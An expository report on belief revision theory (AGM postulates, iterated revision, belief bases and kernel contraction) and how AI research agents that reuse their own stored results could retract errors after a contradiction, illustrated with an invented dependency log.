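# How AI Reasoners That Build on Their Own Results Should Revise Them After a Contradiction

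## How one wrong result comes to support many later ones

Belief revision is the study of how a reasoner should change what it accepts when new information conflicts with it. Philosophers, database researchers and computer scientists have all worked on the problem. Suppose someone accepts p, accepts q, and accepts that p and q together guarantee r, and then learns that r is false. They have to give up at least one of the three earlier beliefs, but logic alone does not determine which. The problem matters in practice for AI systems that do research, because they start new work from their own earlier conclusions, and dozens of results may now depend on a mistake made last month.

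### A system that keeps its conclusions

Most AI agents (programs in which a language model works through a task step by step, using tools) start each task afresh. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on systems with lasting memory, describes the usual agent as one that takes a task, reasons, acts, answers and resets. A wrong answer to one question therefore doesn't carry over into the next.

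Research agents increasingly carry results from one session to the next. In *Épi*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that works on mathematical investigations over many sessions. At the end of a session, it records its findings and writes a handover note. It also stores lessons and dead ends for later sessions to retrieve. A verified finding can become the value to beat in the next investigation. A fixed checking program tests each candidate construction or bound, which keeps out many errors. Lessons and dead ends are harder to check this way, but they still influence what the agent tries next. *AutoSci* (2026) describes a similar design, in which papers, experiments and reviews persist from one project to the next.

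Keeping results clearly helped Épi, which set 120 records on bounds and constructions, but the effect of keeping a wrong result is much less clear. For two other discovery agents, DeepScientist and EvoScientist, Ding and colleagues found no measurements of recovery after a promoted finding turned out to be false. Only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed offered any way to roll back stored state, and none of them reported how often recovery succeeded. The survey is a scoped map of the field, not a census, so these counts are rough.

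In this report, the record is all the claims the reasoner has stored as accepted. A premise is a claim in the record that the reasoner did not derive from other claims there, such as a measurement or a published constant. A derivation is a chain of steps from premises to a conclusion. One claim is a logical consequence of others if it must be true whenever they are all true. A contradiction is a claim together with its negation, and a set of claims is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. A dependent conclusion is one whose derivation uses a given claim, directly or through other results. To retract a claim is to stop using it as accepted, whether or not its text stays on file.

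Valid reasoning guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true. A reasoner that starts from a false premise can reach a false conclusion without making an invalid step. Someone who then checks only the latest step will find nothing wrong with it.

### What a contradiction does to a classical reasoner

In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, a contradiction implies every statement. Logicians call this explosion. The argument takes four lines. Let p and q be any two claims, however unrelated.

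1. p. (The record contains it.)
2. not-p. (The record contains this too.)
3. p or q. (From line 1, since an "or" statement is true as long as one of its parts is.)
4. q. (From lines 2 and 3: one of the two parts holds, and it is not p.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits the argument to William of Soissons, a twelfth-century logician. Nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed explosion, and it became orthodox only when logic took mathematical form in the late nineteenth century. Explosion also follows more quickly from the definition of consequence, because p and not-p are never true together, so there is no situation in which both are true and q is false.

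A classical reasoner with one contradiction in its record can derive both "last week's proof is correct" and "last week's proof is not correct", and it can derive opposite answers to any other question in the same way. The record then carries no information, because it supports every answer equally.

No real system derives everything that follows from a contradiction, but a derivation that happens to use both sides of a hidden conflict can return an arbitrary answer even though every step is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises this worry about computers that both store information and infer from it, since data-entry mistakes or multiple sources often make their information inconsistent. Removing contradictions as they turn up doesn't fully solve the problem, because no general algorithm detects every logical falsehood.

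### How errors add up

Suppose a reasoner takes N steps, and each step independently has probability ε of being wrong. The chance that all N are correct is then (1 − ε)^N. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that this is at most e^(−εN), so the chance shrinks exponentially as N grows. With an error rate of 1% per step, it falls below one half at step 69, to about 37% at step 100, and to under 1% by step 500. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% allows about ten times as many steps for the same chance, which then reaches 37% after 1,000 steps.

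This arithmetic is a useful baseline but a poor forecast, because errors share causes. One shared cause is the record itself, since ten conclusions that rest on the same false premise can all be wrong for the same reason.

Results can also share errors because the same model produced them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on small models that estimated unknown quantities. In four comparisons, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.73 to 0.91. The errors of answers from different models correlated less, but still at 0.37 to 0.60. The cause is unsettled. Similar training text, quirks of the questions and mistakes in the answer key would all produce the pattern, though an audit of the key suggests that its mistakes are not the main source.

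Models also tend to make the same errors on multiple-choice tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more in their errors, so a second good model is a weaker check on the first than you would expect from its score.

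Jeannot (2026) argues in *The Industrialization of Research* that in automated science, if the agents that propose, test and validate a result share a model and its blind spots, a late check repeats the early mistake. Jeannot does not measure this effect, and the argument probably makes human science look better than it is, since whole fields have shared a bad method for years. The mechanism is still plausible, given the correlations above.

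Dependence between errors can push the chance of a fully correct run well above or well below the formula's value, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Shared causes therefore don't necessarily make the 37% figure too optimistic. If each of 100 steps has a 1% error rate, but a single shared cause spoils either all of them or none, the record is entirely clean 99% of the time. If instead exactly one step in every hundred fails, the record is never clean. Both cases average one error per hundred steps, the same as the independent case.

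When errors share a common cause, they cluster in the same records. Most records have fewer errors than the formula predicts, and a few have far more. The wrong entries in those few tend to agree with each other, so comparing entries may reveal no contradiction.

Data on actual agents fit the simple formula only loosely. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones. For most of the models, the drop was steeper than the formula predicts. The paper attributes this to an agent's tendency to persist in a mistake once it has made one. That may be right, and experiments do show that models err more when their context contains earlier errors, but longer tasks may also be harder at each step. The decline also levelled off, with average success rates of 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones.

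The formula also leaves out repair. Wang and colleagues illustrate the value of repair with a small model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. About one run in ten gets through 100 steps without failing for good if contaminated runs never recover, compared with about six in ten if they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step. These numbers are invented, but it seems right that over a long run the rate of repair can matter as much as the rate of error.

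### The example log

The example log, a small invented record, illustrates the choices. It has four premises (A, B, C and D) and five results. Each premise can stand for anything a research system might accept, such as a published constant, a measured value or a lemma.

| Result | Follows from |
|---|---|
| R1 | A and B |
| R2 | R1 and C |
| R3 | B and D |
| R4 | R1; also, separately, D |
| R5 | R2 and R3 |

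Even here, an entry's reliability depends on the premises and steps behind it. If each premise and each step independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the two premises and one step behind R3 are all correct with probability 0.99^3, about 97%. R5 depends on all four premises and on four steps, so the probability drops to 0.99^8, about 92%. A single mistake in B leaves four of the five results without a sound derivation.

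A new observation, O, then contradicts R2. R2 ultimately follows from A, B and C, so A, B, C and O cannot all be true. Dropping D would not remove the conflict. The reasoner has four simple ways to resolve it, with different drawbacks.

| Give up | Results with no derivation left | Results that still stand |
|---|---|---|
| A | R1, R2, R5 | R3, R4 |
| B | R1, R2, R3, R5 | R4 |
| C | R2, R5 | R1, R3, R4 |
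| O | none | all five |

In the first row, R1 cannot be derived without A, R2 cannot be derived without R1, and R5 cannot be derived without R2. R3 is unaffected because its derivation did not use A. R4 can no longer be derived from R1, but it can still be derived from D.

The lost results differ in status. If the reasoner gives up A but keeps B, C and O, then R2 is false, because O contradicts it. R1 must also be false, because R1 and C together imply R2. R5 has lost its only supporting argument, but nothing contradicts it, so it may still be true.

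To choose well what to reject, the reasoner needs some indication of how far to trust each entry, which the log does not contain. Counting lost results is not enough. Rejecting O loses none, so a reasoner that minimised losses would reject the observation here, and would do the same whenever a new observation conflicted with established work. It would therefore never use a new observation to correct that work. Among the premises, rejecting C loses the fewest results, but that is no evidence that C is false.

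The table assumes that each derivation is valid, but a step can itself be the mistake, which makes it a fifth suspect. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in one OpenAI mathematics manuscript also invalidated the construction behind two dependent papers. The usual way to allow for a faulty step is to write the step down as another premise, here "if R1 and C, then R2". Giving up that premise means also giving up R2 and R5, just as giving up C does.

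### What the reasoner has to do

Once O is in, the reasoner faces several separate tasks, and a system can be good at one and hopeless at the next:

- notice that O and R2 conflict;
- limit the effects of the conflict while nobody knows where the fault lies;
- choose what to give up;
- retract the conclusions that depended on it;
- restore, or never drop, whatever has other support.

AI agents can have evidence of an error and still fail to correct it. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the run contained evidence against the error before the failure appeared. In 41 of those 68, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent ever mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on regardless. When agents did respond, they usually made a new plan or tried again, and no response fully removed the faulty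 state. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. Human annotators have not checked these labels, and because every run in the sample failed, we cannot tell from them how often agents use such evidence and go on to succeed.

Limiting the effects is a separate task from finding the fault, because the search can take time and work may have to continue meanwhile. In the example log, it seems reasonable to keep using R4, which rests only on D. R3 is more doubtful because it rests on B. Classical logic doesn't allow this distinction while O and R2 are both accepted, because everything follows from a contradiction, including R3, R4 and their negations.

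Retracting a wrong result requires knowing which later results relied on it. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) distinguishes two cases. If each derived claim carries a note of its support, a program can follow the notes and remove exactly the claims that have lost their support, as far as the notes capture the real dependence. If an assumption has shaped later work without any note, deleting the assumption may leave its influence in place. A research agent could easily face both cases at once, since it may record that R2 came from R1 and C, but not that R2 was the reason it stopped looking at another method.

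If the reasoner gives up A and discards everything that depends on it, it should restore R4, because D also supports R4. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a repair method for agent memories that looks for independent support before it discards an entry. The method does not count two affected entries as support for each other, since that could keep a pair of bad claims in memory indefinitely. However, it treats any memory that has not been diagnosed as faulty as admissible, even if nobody has verified it. The reasoner could therefore keep R4 because of D when D may also be wrong.

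These tasks call for different kinds of evidence. Much of the relevant work on limiting the damage and choosing what to give up is formal theory. A proof can show which policies meet a stated set of requirements, but not that the requirements suit a particular system. Algorithms for retracting and restoring claims have guarantees that hold only if the system has stored its justifications (the statements of which claims it derived each conclusion from) completely and correctly. Experiments are needed to test whether a language model notices a conflict, or actually stops relying on a claim it has withdrawn. Experimenters who plant an error know the right answer, but the records they use are usually short and artificial. Real research records are long and messy, but nobody has a complete list of their errors.

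## AGM theory: changing a body of beliefs with the least loss

Most formal work on choosing which claims to give up starts from AGM theory, named after its founders, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Their paper *On the logic of theory change* (1985, reprinted 2016) combined two earlier projects. Gärdenfors had been formulating general conditions that a change of belief should meet, and Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying one procedure for removing a claim.

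AGM theory is based on the idea that information takes effort to get, so a reasoner that has to change its beliefs should lose as little information as possible. Gärdenfors (1992) concedes in *Belief Revision* that this loss is hard to quantify. The theory therefore sets out conditions, called postulates, that any reasonable change must meet, and then describes procedures that meet them.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

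In AGM theory, the claims a reasoner accepts form a belief set, a set of claims that contains all its own logical consequences. Cn(X) stands for everything that follows logically from the claims in X, so K is a belief set when K = Cn(K). Belief sets are infinite, since a set that contains p must also contain "p or q" for every claim q. No real system could store one in full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) follows the philosopher Isaac Levi in reading K as everything the reasoner is committed to, including consequences it has never worked out.

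There are three basic ways to change K:

- Expansion, K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}), adds p and everything that then follows, with no check for conflicts.
- Contraction, K÷p, removes p and adds nothing.
- Revision, K∗p, adds p and removes whatever has to go to keep the result consistent.

Logic alone defines expansion, but not contraction or revision. Deleting p is not enough to contract by p, because other claims in K may still imply it. There are usually several ways to break that implication.

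The reasoner must also decide which weaker consequences of a rejected belief to keep. Gärdenfors's example is a database that contains "all European swans are white" and then receives a report of a black swan from Sweden. If it drops the general claim, it could keep "all European swans except this one are white", or only "all European swans except some of the Swedish ones are white". A research system has the same choice whenever a counterexample refutes a general result, and the right choice depends on whether the counterexample looks like a fluke.

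Revision reduces to the other two operations. To learn p, the reasoner first gives up ¬p (the negation of p) and then adds p:

K∗p = (K÷¬p)+p

This is the Levi identity. In the example log, the record implies that O is false. The reasoner first stops accepting "O is false", which requires giving up at least one of A, B and C, and then adds O.

Revision applies when the reasoner was wrong about a fixed situation. If the situation itself has changed, a different logic applies. Suppose a reasoner knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If it learns that there is a book, it should conclude that there is no magazine. If it learns instead that someone has since put a book there, it should not draw that conclusion, because the magazine may already have been on the table. A research record also contains changes in the situation. When an agent beats its own best value,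 the old entry was true when the agent stored it, and the results that used it may be fine. One remedy is to attach a time to each claim.

### The postulates

In the tables below, p ∈ K means K contains p, ⊆ means "is part of", ∩ means "the elements shared by", and ∧ means "and". The first six postulates in each table are the basic ones, and the last two govern changes that involve a conjunction.

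| Contraction | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K÷p = Cn(K÷p) | The result is a belief set. |
| Success | If p is not a logical truth, p ∉ K÷p | The reasoner no longer accepts p. |
| Inclusion | K÷p ⊆ K | Nothing new comes in. |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K÷p = K | Giving up a claim it never held changes nothing. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K÷p = K÷q | Wording makes no difference. |
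| Recovery | K ⊆ (K÷p)+p | Adding p back restores everything lost. |
| Conjunctive overlap | (K÷p) ∩ (K÷q) ⊆ K÷(p∧q) | A claim that survives giving up p, and also survives giving up q, survives giving up "p and q". |
| Conjunctive inclusion | If p ∉ K÷(p∧q), then K÷(p∧q) ⊆ K÷p | If giving up "p and q" costs the reasoner p, it also costs everything that giving up p alone would. |

| Revision | In symbols | In words |
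|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗p = Cn(K∗p) | The result is a belief set. |
| Success | p ∈ K∗p | The reasoner accepts the new claim. |
| Inclusion | K∗p ⊆ K+p | Nothing comes in beyond p and what follows from p and the old beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K∗p = K+p | If p conflicts with nothing, the reasoner simply adds it. |
| Consistency | K∗p is consistent if p is | A possible claim never leads to a contradiction. |
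| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K∗p = K∗q | Wording makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K∗(p∧q) ⊆ (K∗p)+q | Learning p and q together yields nothing beyond learning p and then adding q. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K∗p, then (K∗p)+q ⊆ K∗(p∧q) | If q fits with the result of learning p, learning both together yields all of that result plus q. |

### Procedures that meet the postulates

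The 1985 paper's main procedure is partial meet contraction. To remove p from K, the reasoner does the following:

1. It finds every largest possible subset of K that does not imply p. These subsets are the remainders.
2. It picks the best remainders, using some selection function.
3. It keeps only the claims that all the chosen remainders share.

Keeping a single remainder would lose less than the third step does. But a reasoner that always keeps just one will, after learning something that conflicts with its record, have a firm opinion on every question its language can express, including questions it has never examined. If it instead chooses all the remainders, it loses too much, keeping only the new claim and its consequences. Sensible selection lies between the two.

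Entrenchment makes the selection orderly by ranking claims according to how reluctantly the reasoner gives them up, with p ≤ q meaning that q is at least as entrenched as p. Gärdenfors requires the ranking to be transitive, to put claims outside K at the bottom, and to put only logical truths at the top. If p implies q, then p ≤ q must also hold. Finally, "p and q" must be as entrenched as the less entrenched of p and q, because giving up either one is enough to give up the pair.

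In the example log, R1 follows from A and B, so the reasoner cannot drop R1 without also dropping A or B. R1 must therefore be at least as entrenched as the weaker of those two premises. In general, a derived result is at least as hard to give up as its weakest premise.

Given such a ranking, q stays when p is removed if q was in K and p < "p or q". In effect, this comparison holds when q is still true in all the most plausible situations in which p is false. If p is a logical truth, nothing is removed.

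Grove's system of spheres, from 1988, makes that picture explicit. A possible world is a complete specification of which claims are true. The worlds that fit everything in K sit at the centre, and each larger sphere around them adds less plausible worlds. When the reasoner learns p, it finds the smallest sphere that contains any worlds where p is true. It then believes whatever holds in all the worlds in that sphere where p is true.

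Representation theorems show that these procedures and the postulates describe the same functions. Alchourrón and colleagues proved that a contraction on a belief set meets the six basic postulates exactly when it is a partial meet contraction. It meets all eight exactly when the selection follows a transitive ranking of the remainders. Entrenchment orderings generate the same class of contractions, and Grove's spheres generate the matching revisions. A designer who implements any of these procedures correctly therefore satisfies the corresponding postulates. But the theorems hold for every admissible ordering, including poorly chosen ones, and they provide no independent reason to accept the postulates.

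### The dispute over recovery

Recovery is the most disputed of the postulates. It requires a reasoner that gives up p and later accepts it again to get back every belief it lost in between. Sometimes this seems right. For example, someone who stops believing there is a dollar in their pocket, and then finds one there, regains their original beliefs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a counterexample to Recovery. I read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then tells me that the book is a novel, so I stop believing that she had any children. Later a reliable source tells me that she did have a child. I should now believe that, but Recovery would also restore my beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter, which I have no reason to hold again.

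Recovery causes trouble because it forces a reasoner that gives up p to keep "if p, then q" for every old belief q. Suppose the reasoner in the example log gives up A in order to give up R1. It must then keep "if R1, then A". If it later proves R1 without using A, it has to accept A again, although the new proof is no evidence for A. This seems to me a serious fault, because a research system should often try to re-derive lost results in other ways.

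Defenders of recovery can reply that attempts to replace it on belief sets have gone badly. Core-retainment, which lets the reasoner drop a claim only if that claim contributed in some way to K's implying p, looks weaker than recovery but implies it on belief sets. Severe withdrawal, which keeps q only if p < q, avoids recovery but ties unrelated beliefs together. Suppose someone believes that their car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, there is at least one of these beliefs that they cannot give up without also giving up the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in July 2026, still lists finding a plausible contraction on belief sets without recovery as an open problem. Recovery does fail if the reasoner contracts a belief base, a finite list of explicitly held claims, instead of a belief set.

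The dispute over recovery is also limited in scope, because recovery makes no difference to revision. Gärdenfors reports that a contraction that meets every other postulate still yields, through the Levi identity, a revision that meets all eight revision postulates. Recovery therefore matters to a research system mainly when the system withdraws a claim without accepting its negation, for instance when it finds a gap in a proof but has no evidence that the theorem is false.

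### Several permitted repairs

When the reasoner in the example log learns O, the success postulate requires it to accept O, but the postulates don't determine which earlier belief it gives up. If the most plausible world in which O holds is one where only A is wrong, the reasoner gives up A. Other plausibility orderings would make it give up B or C instead, and each of these revisions meets all eight postulates.

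Revision can also leave open which premise is wrong. If "only A is wrong" and "only C is wrong" are equally plausible, and every other possibility is less plausible, the reasoner ends up believing that exactly one of A and C is wrong. It keeps B and D, and with them R3 and R4. It rejects R2 and neither accepts nor rejects R1. This is probably the best response when the reasoner cannot tell whether A or C is at fault.

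The postulates also permit a reasoner to respond to any conflict by discarding its whole record and keeping only the new claim and its consequences. In terms of spheres, this reasoner has one sphere for its current beliefs and one for everything else. In the example log it would lose D and R4, which have nothing to do with the conflict, so the postulates do not guarantee that a revision loses little. The logician Rohit Parikh and others have proposed further conditions that protect beliefs unconnected with the new claim, and these are compatible with the AGM postulates.

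The ordering therefore largely determines which beliefs are given up, and the theory does not supply it. Gärdenfors considers this correct, and thinks it would be a mistake to expect logic alone to determine the result. It still leaves a gap for anyone building a system. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of belief revision and its implementation, note that the theory offers little guidance on how to obtain an ordering from users, data or experts.

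The usual suggestion is to protect claims with high explanatory power, so that a law of nature outranks a single fact. I think this is risky for a system that builds on its own results. A premise that supports many results would rank high because it is so useful, so the mistakes that had spread furthest would be the hardest to remove. Ranking claims by how well they have survived independent checks looks safer, but it requires a history of those checks, which many records lack.

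Delgrande et al. (2025) instead assign probabilities to possible worlds, let an agent believe claims even when their probability is below 1, and show that this approach corresponds to the AGM postulates. A designer would then have to estimate probabilities instead of ranks. This may be no easier, but there are established ways to check whether probability estimates are accurate.

### Revising more than once

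A reasoner that keeps extending its record will meet many contradictions. AGM theory determines the belief set after a revision but doesn't limit how the rest of the ordering changes, so it leaves open how the reasoner responds to the next contradiction. *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (Darwiche and Pearl, 1997) argues that the AGM postulates therefore permit improper responses to a sequence of observations, and proposes four more postulates.

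In the next table, E is the reasoner's whole state, including its ordering. The formulas concern the beliefs that result.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words | Effect on the ordering when the reasoner learns p |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | If q implies p, then E∗p∗q = E∗q | A more specific claim makes the earlier, vaguer one redundant. | The p-worlds keep their order among themselves. |
| C2 | If q implies ¬p, then E∗p∗q = E∗q | If two inputs contradict each other, the later one prevails. | The ¬p-worlds keep their order among themselves. |
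| C3 | If p ∈ E∗q, then p ∈ E∗p∗q | If learning q alone would lead to p, then learning p first does no harm to p. | A p-world that was more plausible than a ¬p-world stays so. |
| C4 | If ¬p ∉ E∗q, then ¬p ∉ E∗p∗q | Learning p never causes the reasoner to reject p later. | A p-world that was at least as plausible as a ¬p-world stays so. |

Many methods meet these postulates. Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, show that the two best known are opposite extremes. Natural revision, usually credited to Craig Boutilier, moves the most plausible p-worlds to the top and leaves the rest of the ordering alone. Lexicographic revision, due to Abhaya Nayak, moves every p-world above every ¬p-world.

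The example log shows how much they can differ. Suppose the reasoner considers four worlds. In the most plausible one, all premises are sound and O is false. The other three, in decreasing order of plausibility, are a world where only A is wrong, one where only C is wrong, and one where only B is wrong. O is true in all three. The reasoner learns O, and then learns that A is sound after all.

| Stage | Natural revision, most plausible first | Lexicographic revision, most plausible first |
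|---|---|---|
| Start | all sound; A wrong; C wrong; B wrong | all sound; A wrong; C wrong; B wrong |
| After learning O | A wrong; all sound; C wrong; B wrong | A wrong; C wrong; B wrong; all sound |
| After learning A | all sound; A wrong; C wrong; B wrong | C wrong; B wrong; all sound; A wrong |

Both methods first reject A. When A turns out to be sound, natural revision gives up the observation O and restores the original ordering exactly. Lexicographic revision keeps O and rejects C.

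None of the four postulates applies here, so they do not settle the matter. C1 and C2 do not apply because A neither implies nor contradicts O. C3 and C4 apply only if learning A by itself would leave the reasoner believing O or undecided about it. The original record already contains A and rejects O, so the reasoner would still reject O after learning A by itself.

The result of natural revision can also depend on the order in which reports arrive. Suppose the reasoner learns that A is sound before it learns O. Under natural revision, the report about A changes nothing, because the reasoner already believed A, and O then makes it give up A. In this case natural revision drops whichever report came first, while lexicographic revision keeps both in either order and rejects C. This dependence on order counts heavily against natural revision for a research system that processes its findings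 in a more or less accidental order.

The best-known objection to natural revision comes from Darwiche and Pearl. In their example, we see a strange animal and take it for a bird. As it comes closer, we see it is red. An expert then establishes that it is not a bird. Natural revision requires us to stop believing that it is red, although the finding has no bearing on its colour. Booth and Meyer therefore add the postulate that if learning q alone would not lead the reasoner to reject p, then learning p and then q should leave the reasoner believing p.

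Booth and Meyer also object to lexicographic revision. Suppose we see a clearly red creature in a wildlife park, and a local tells us that if it is red, it must be a bird. It comes closer, and we see that it is not a bird. We should keep our observation that it is red and drop the local's rule. But lexicographic revision keeps the rule because it is newer, so we would conclude that the creature is not red.

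Booth and Meyer's alternative, restrained revision, changes the ordering as little as their new postulate allows. It works like natural revision, except that it also breaks ties in favour of the p-worlds. It gets both animal cases right, provided that red and non-red non-birds were equally plausible in the first one. The example log has no ties to break, so restrained revision gives up O, as natural revision does. Another example from Darwiche and Pearl counts against it. We believe that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder, then get persuasive evidence against John, and then persuasive evidence against Mary. Under restrained revision we conclude that John is innocent, though it would be more natural to conclude that both were involved.

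*Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision* (Liberatore, 2023) gives the diagnosis I find most useful. A man believes that his cat has escaped from a railway station. Outside, he hears meowing under a truck. Then the station calls to say that the cat is inside. He should still believe that he heard meowing. But if he had instead glimpsed a shape under the truck and taken it for a cat because his cat was loose, he should now doubt that it was a cat. In both stories the inputs have the form x, then y, then not-x, so no method that uses only this sequence can get both right.

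The missing information is whether y holds in general or only if x does. Natural revision treats every input as conditional on current beliefs, which suits the example of the glimpsed shape but not that of the sound. In the example log, when A is reinstated, the reasoner should keep O if it is a direct reading that does not depend on A, but drop O if it came from reanalysing data on the assumption that A was wrong. The reasoner can make this distinction only if it stores what each input depended on when it came in.

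### Whether the newest claim should win

All these methods satisfy the success postulate, so they always accept the latest input. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, maintains that AGM theory concerns rational revision, so people who break the postulates in real life are revising irrationally. That defence does not work well for the success postulate, because a laboratory can rationally disregard one wild reading from a faulty sensor.

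Non-prioritized revision is the general name for methods that may turn an input away. There are several versions, and they treat O differently:

- Semi-revision accepts O only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it conflicts with.
- Screened revision protects a set of core beliefs. If the core is A and B, the reasoner accepts O and gives up C. If the core is A, B and C, it rejects O.
- Credibility-limited revision accepts O if O belongs to a set of credible claims, and otherwise leaves the record unchanged.
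- Selective revision can accept a part of the input. If O reports a value of exactly 4.2, the reasoner might accept only that the value lies between 3 and 6.

A fixed core is dangerous if the reasoner may be wrong about it. If B is the false premise and the core protects it, the reasoner will reject something else in every repair. Credibility-limited revision has a similar weakness if the reasoner counts a claim as credible only when it fits the existing record.

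The case for accepting the newest claim over older ones is weakest when the claim is the reasoner's own output. In AGM theory, a valid derivation from the belief set K can't be new input, because K already contains everything that follows from it. If the reasoner validly derives something that contradicts its record, the record was already inconsistent. All inconsistent records have the same belief set, which contains every claim, so contraction can't recover what distinguished one record from another. The reasoner's output can therefore be new information only if it goes beyond deduction, as an estimate or an experimental finding does, or if one of the steps may be invalid. In both cases the output may well be wrong.

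The success postulate gives every new claim the same priority, even though some are much more likely to be wrong than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fresh result conflicts with A, B and C taken together. The fresh result has a 5% chance of being wrong and each premise has a 1% chance, independently. Given that at least one of the four is wrong, the chance that the fresh result is wrong is 0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.99^3), or about 64%. If the new claim is instead an instrument reading with a 0.5% error rate, its chance of being wrong is about 14%, and each premise's is about 29%.

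An older entry deserves more trust if it has passed checks it could have failed, not merely because it is old. Repeated use is weak evidence if nobody checked the results, and checks by the same model are weaker evidence than independent ones. A sensible policy would probably be to accept direct observations from reliable instruments by default, and to weigh the reasoner's own new conclusions against the claims they contradict. The information needed for that comparison has to be stored outside K. As Camargo points out, traditional AGM theory handles beliefs about the world but not beliefs about the reasoner's own state, such as the belief that a claim has passed two independent checks.

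### How hard revision is to compute

The worked case was simplified to four worlds. Four premises can be true or false in 16 combinations, and 40 premises in about a trillion, so no system can list and rank every world for a record of realistic size. Listing the remainders is also impractical, and Gärdenfors calls the computation overwhelming. Entrenchment is easier to use because, once the claims are ranked, deciding whether one survives takes only a comparison.

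Almeida and Casals describe AGM revision as generally co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if a computer can quickly check a proof of any "no" answer. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a fast method that solves all of them. AGM revision is at least this hard, because when the record is empty, asking whether the reasoner believes q after learning p is the same as asking whether p implies q, which is co-NP-complete. Gärdenfors reports a result by Bernhard Nebel that is consistent with this classification. Among the methods Nebel studied, those that work from a finite base and meet all the AGM postulates are no harder than ordinary logical derivation.

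In general, though, that label understates the difficulty. *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions* (Eiter and Gottlob, 1993) studies questions of the form "if I learned p1, and then p2, and so on, would I believe q?" Such questions are Π₂ᵖ-complete, and most researchers believe that Π₂ᵖ is harder than co-NP. Roughly, Π₂ᵖ covers questions of the form "for every x, is there a y such that an easily checked condition holds?" If the question may also contain negations between the steps, it becomes PSPACE-complete. PSPACE covers everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time, and researchers believe it is harder still.

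These are worst-case results, and programs for logical problems often handle large practical cases well. Still, a system with a long record may not get an exact answer every time it revises. It may have to approximate or search only part of the record, and either way it may lose the guarantees that the postulates provide.

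## Whether a conclusion should be dropped when its premises are

Suppose the reasoner in the example log learns that A is false, perhaps because A was a published constant and the publisher has corrected it. R1 came from A and B, and nothing else in the log supports it. R1 may still be true, but the reasoner should presumably stop building on it until someone derives it another way.

AGM theory doesn't guarantee that a conclusion is dropped when its premises are. As Gärdenfors points out, a belief set has no markers that separate basic beliefs from derived ones, so A, B and R1 have the same status in it. When the reasoner contracts by A, some of the largest subsets that no longer imply A still contain R1. A contraction that selects only those subsets keeps R1.

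The entrenchment ordering can prevent this, but awkwardly. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) discusses an example of Gärdenfors's. Someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, so they believe that Oscar is wearing his hat. Then they give up the belief that it is raining. If "it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat" is more entrenched than "it is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat", they keep the belief about the hat, which makes sense if Oscar wears it in all weather. If the ranking is reversed, they lose that belief, which makes sense if he wears the hat only for the rain. An ordering can reflect that R1 depended on A, but only if somebody ranks "A or R1" and "A or not-R1" correctly, and does the same for every other premise and result.

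### Belief bases and kernel contraction

A belief base is a finite list of the claims the reasoner holds explicitly, and everything else it believes must follow from them. If the derivations in the example log are valid, {A, B, C, D} is a base for the whole log. Deleting A leaves {B, C, D}, which still implies R3 and R4 but not R1, R2 or R5. The reasoner doesn't need to rank anything to get this result, because R1 was not in the base.

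Deletion takes more work when the unwanted claim is itself a derived one. In *Kernel Contraction* (1994), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a general method:

1. Find every kernel of the unwanted claim. A kernel is a subset of the base that implies the claim and would no longer imply it if any member were missing.
2. Choose at least one member of each kernel.
3. Delete the chosen members, and keep whatever the remaining list implies.

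To give up R2, the reasoner finds its one kernel, {A, B, C}, and deletes at least one of the three. Choosing which to delete is a separate problem that the method leaves open. D is not in any kernel of R2, so the reasoner keeps D and R4 whichever of the three it deletes.

R4 has two kernels, {A, B} and {D}, because the log contains two derivations of it. To give up R4, the reasoner must delete D and also A or B, and either way all five results lose their derivations. If the base also listed the derivation steps as claims, the reasoner could instead delete "if R1, then R4" and "if D, then R4", and lose only R4.

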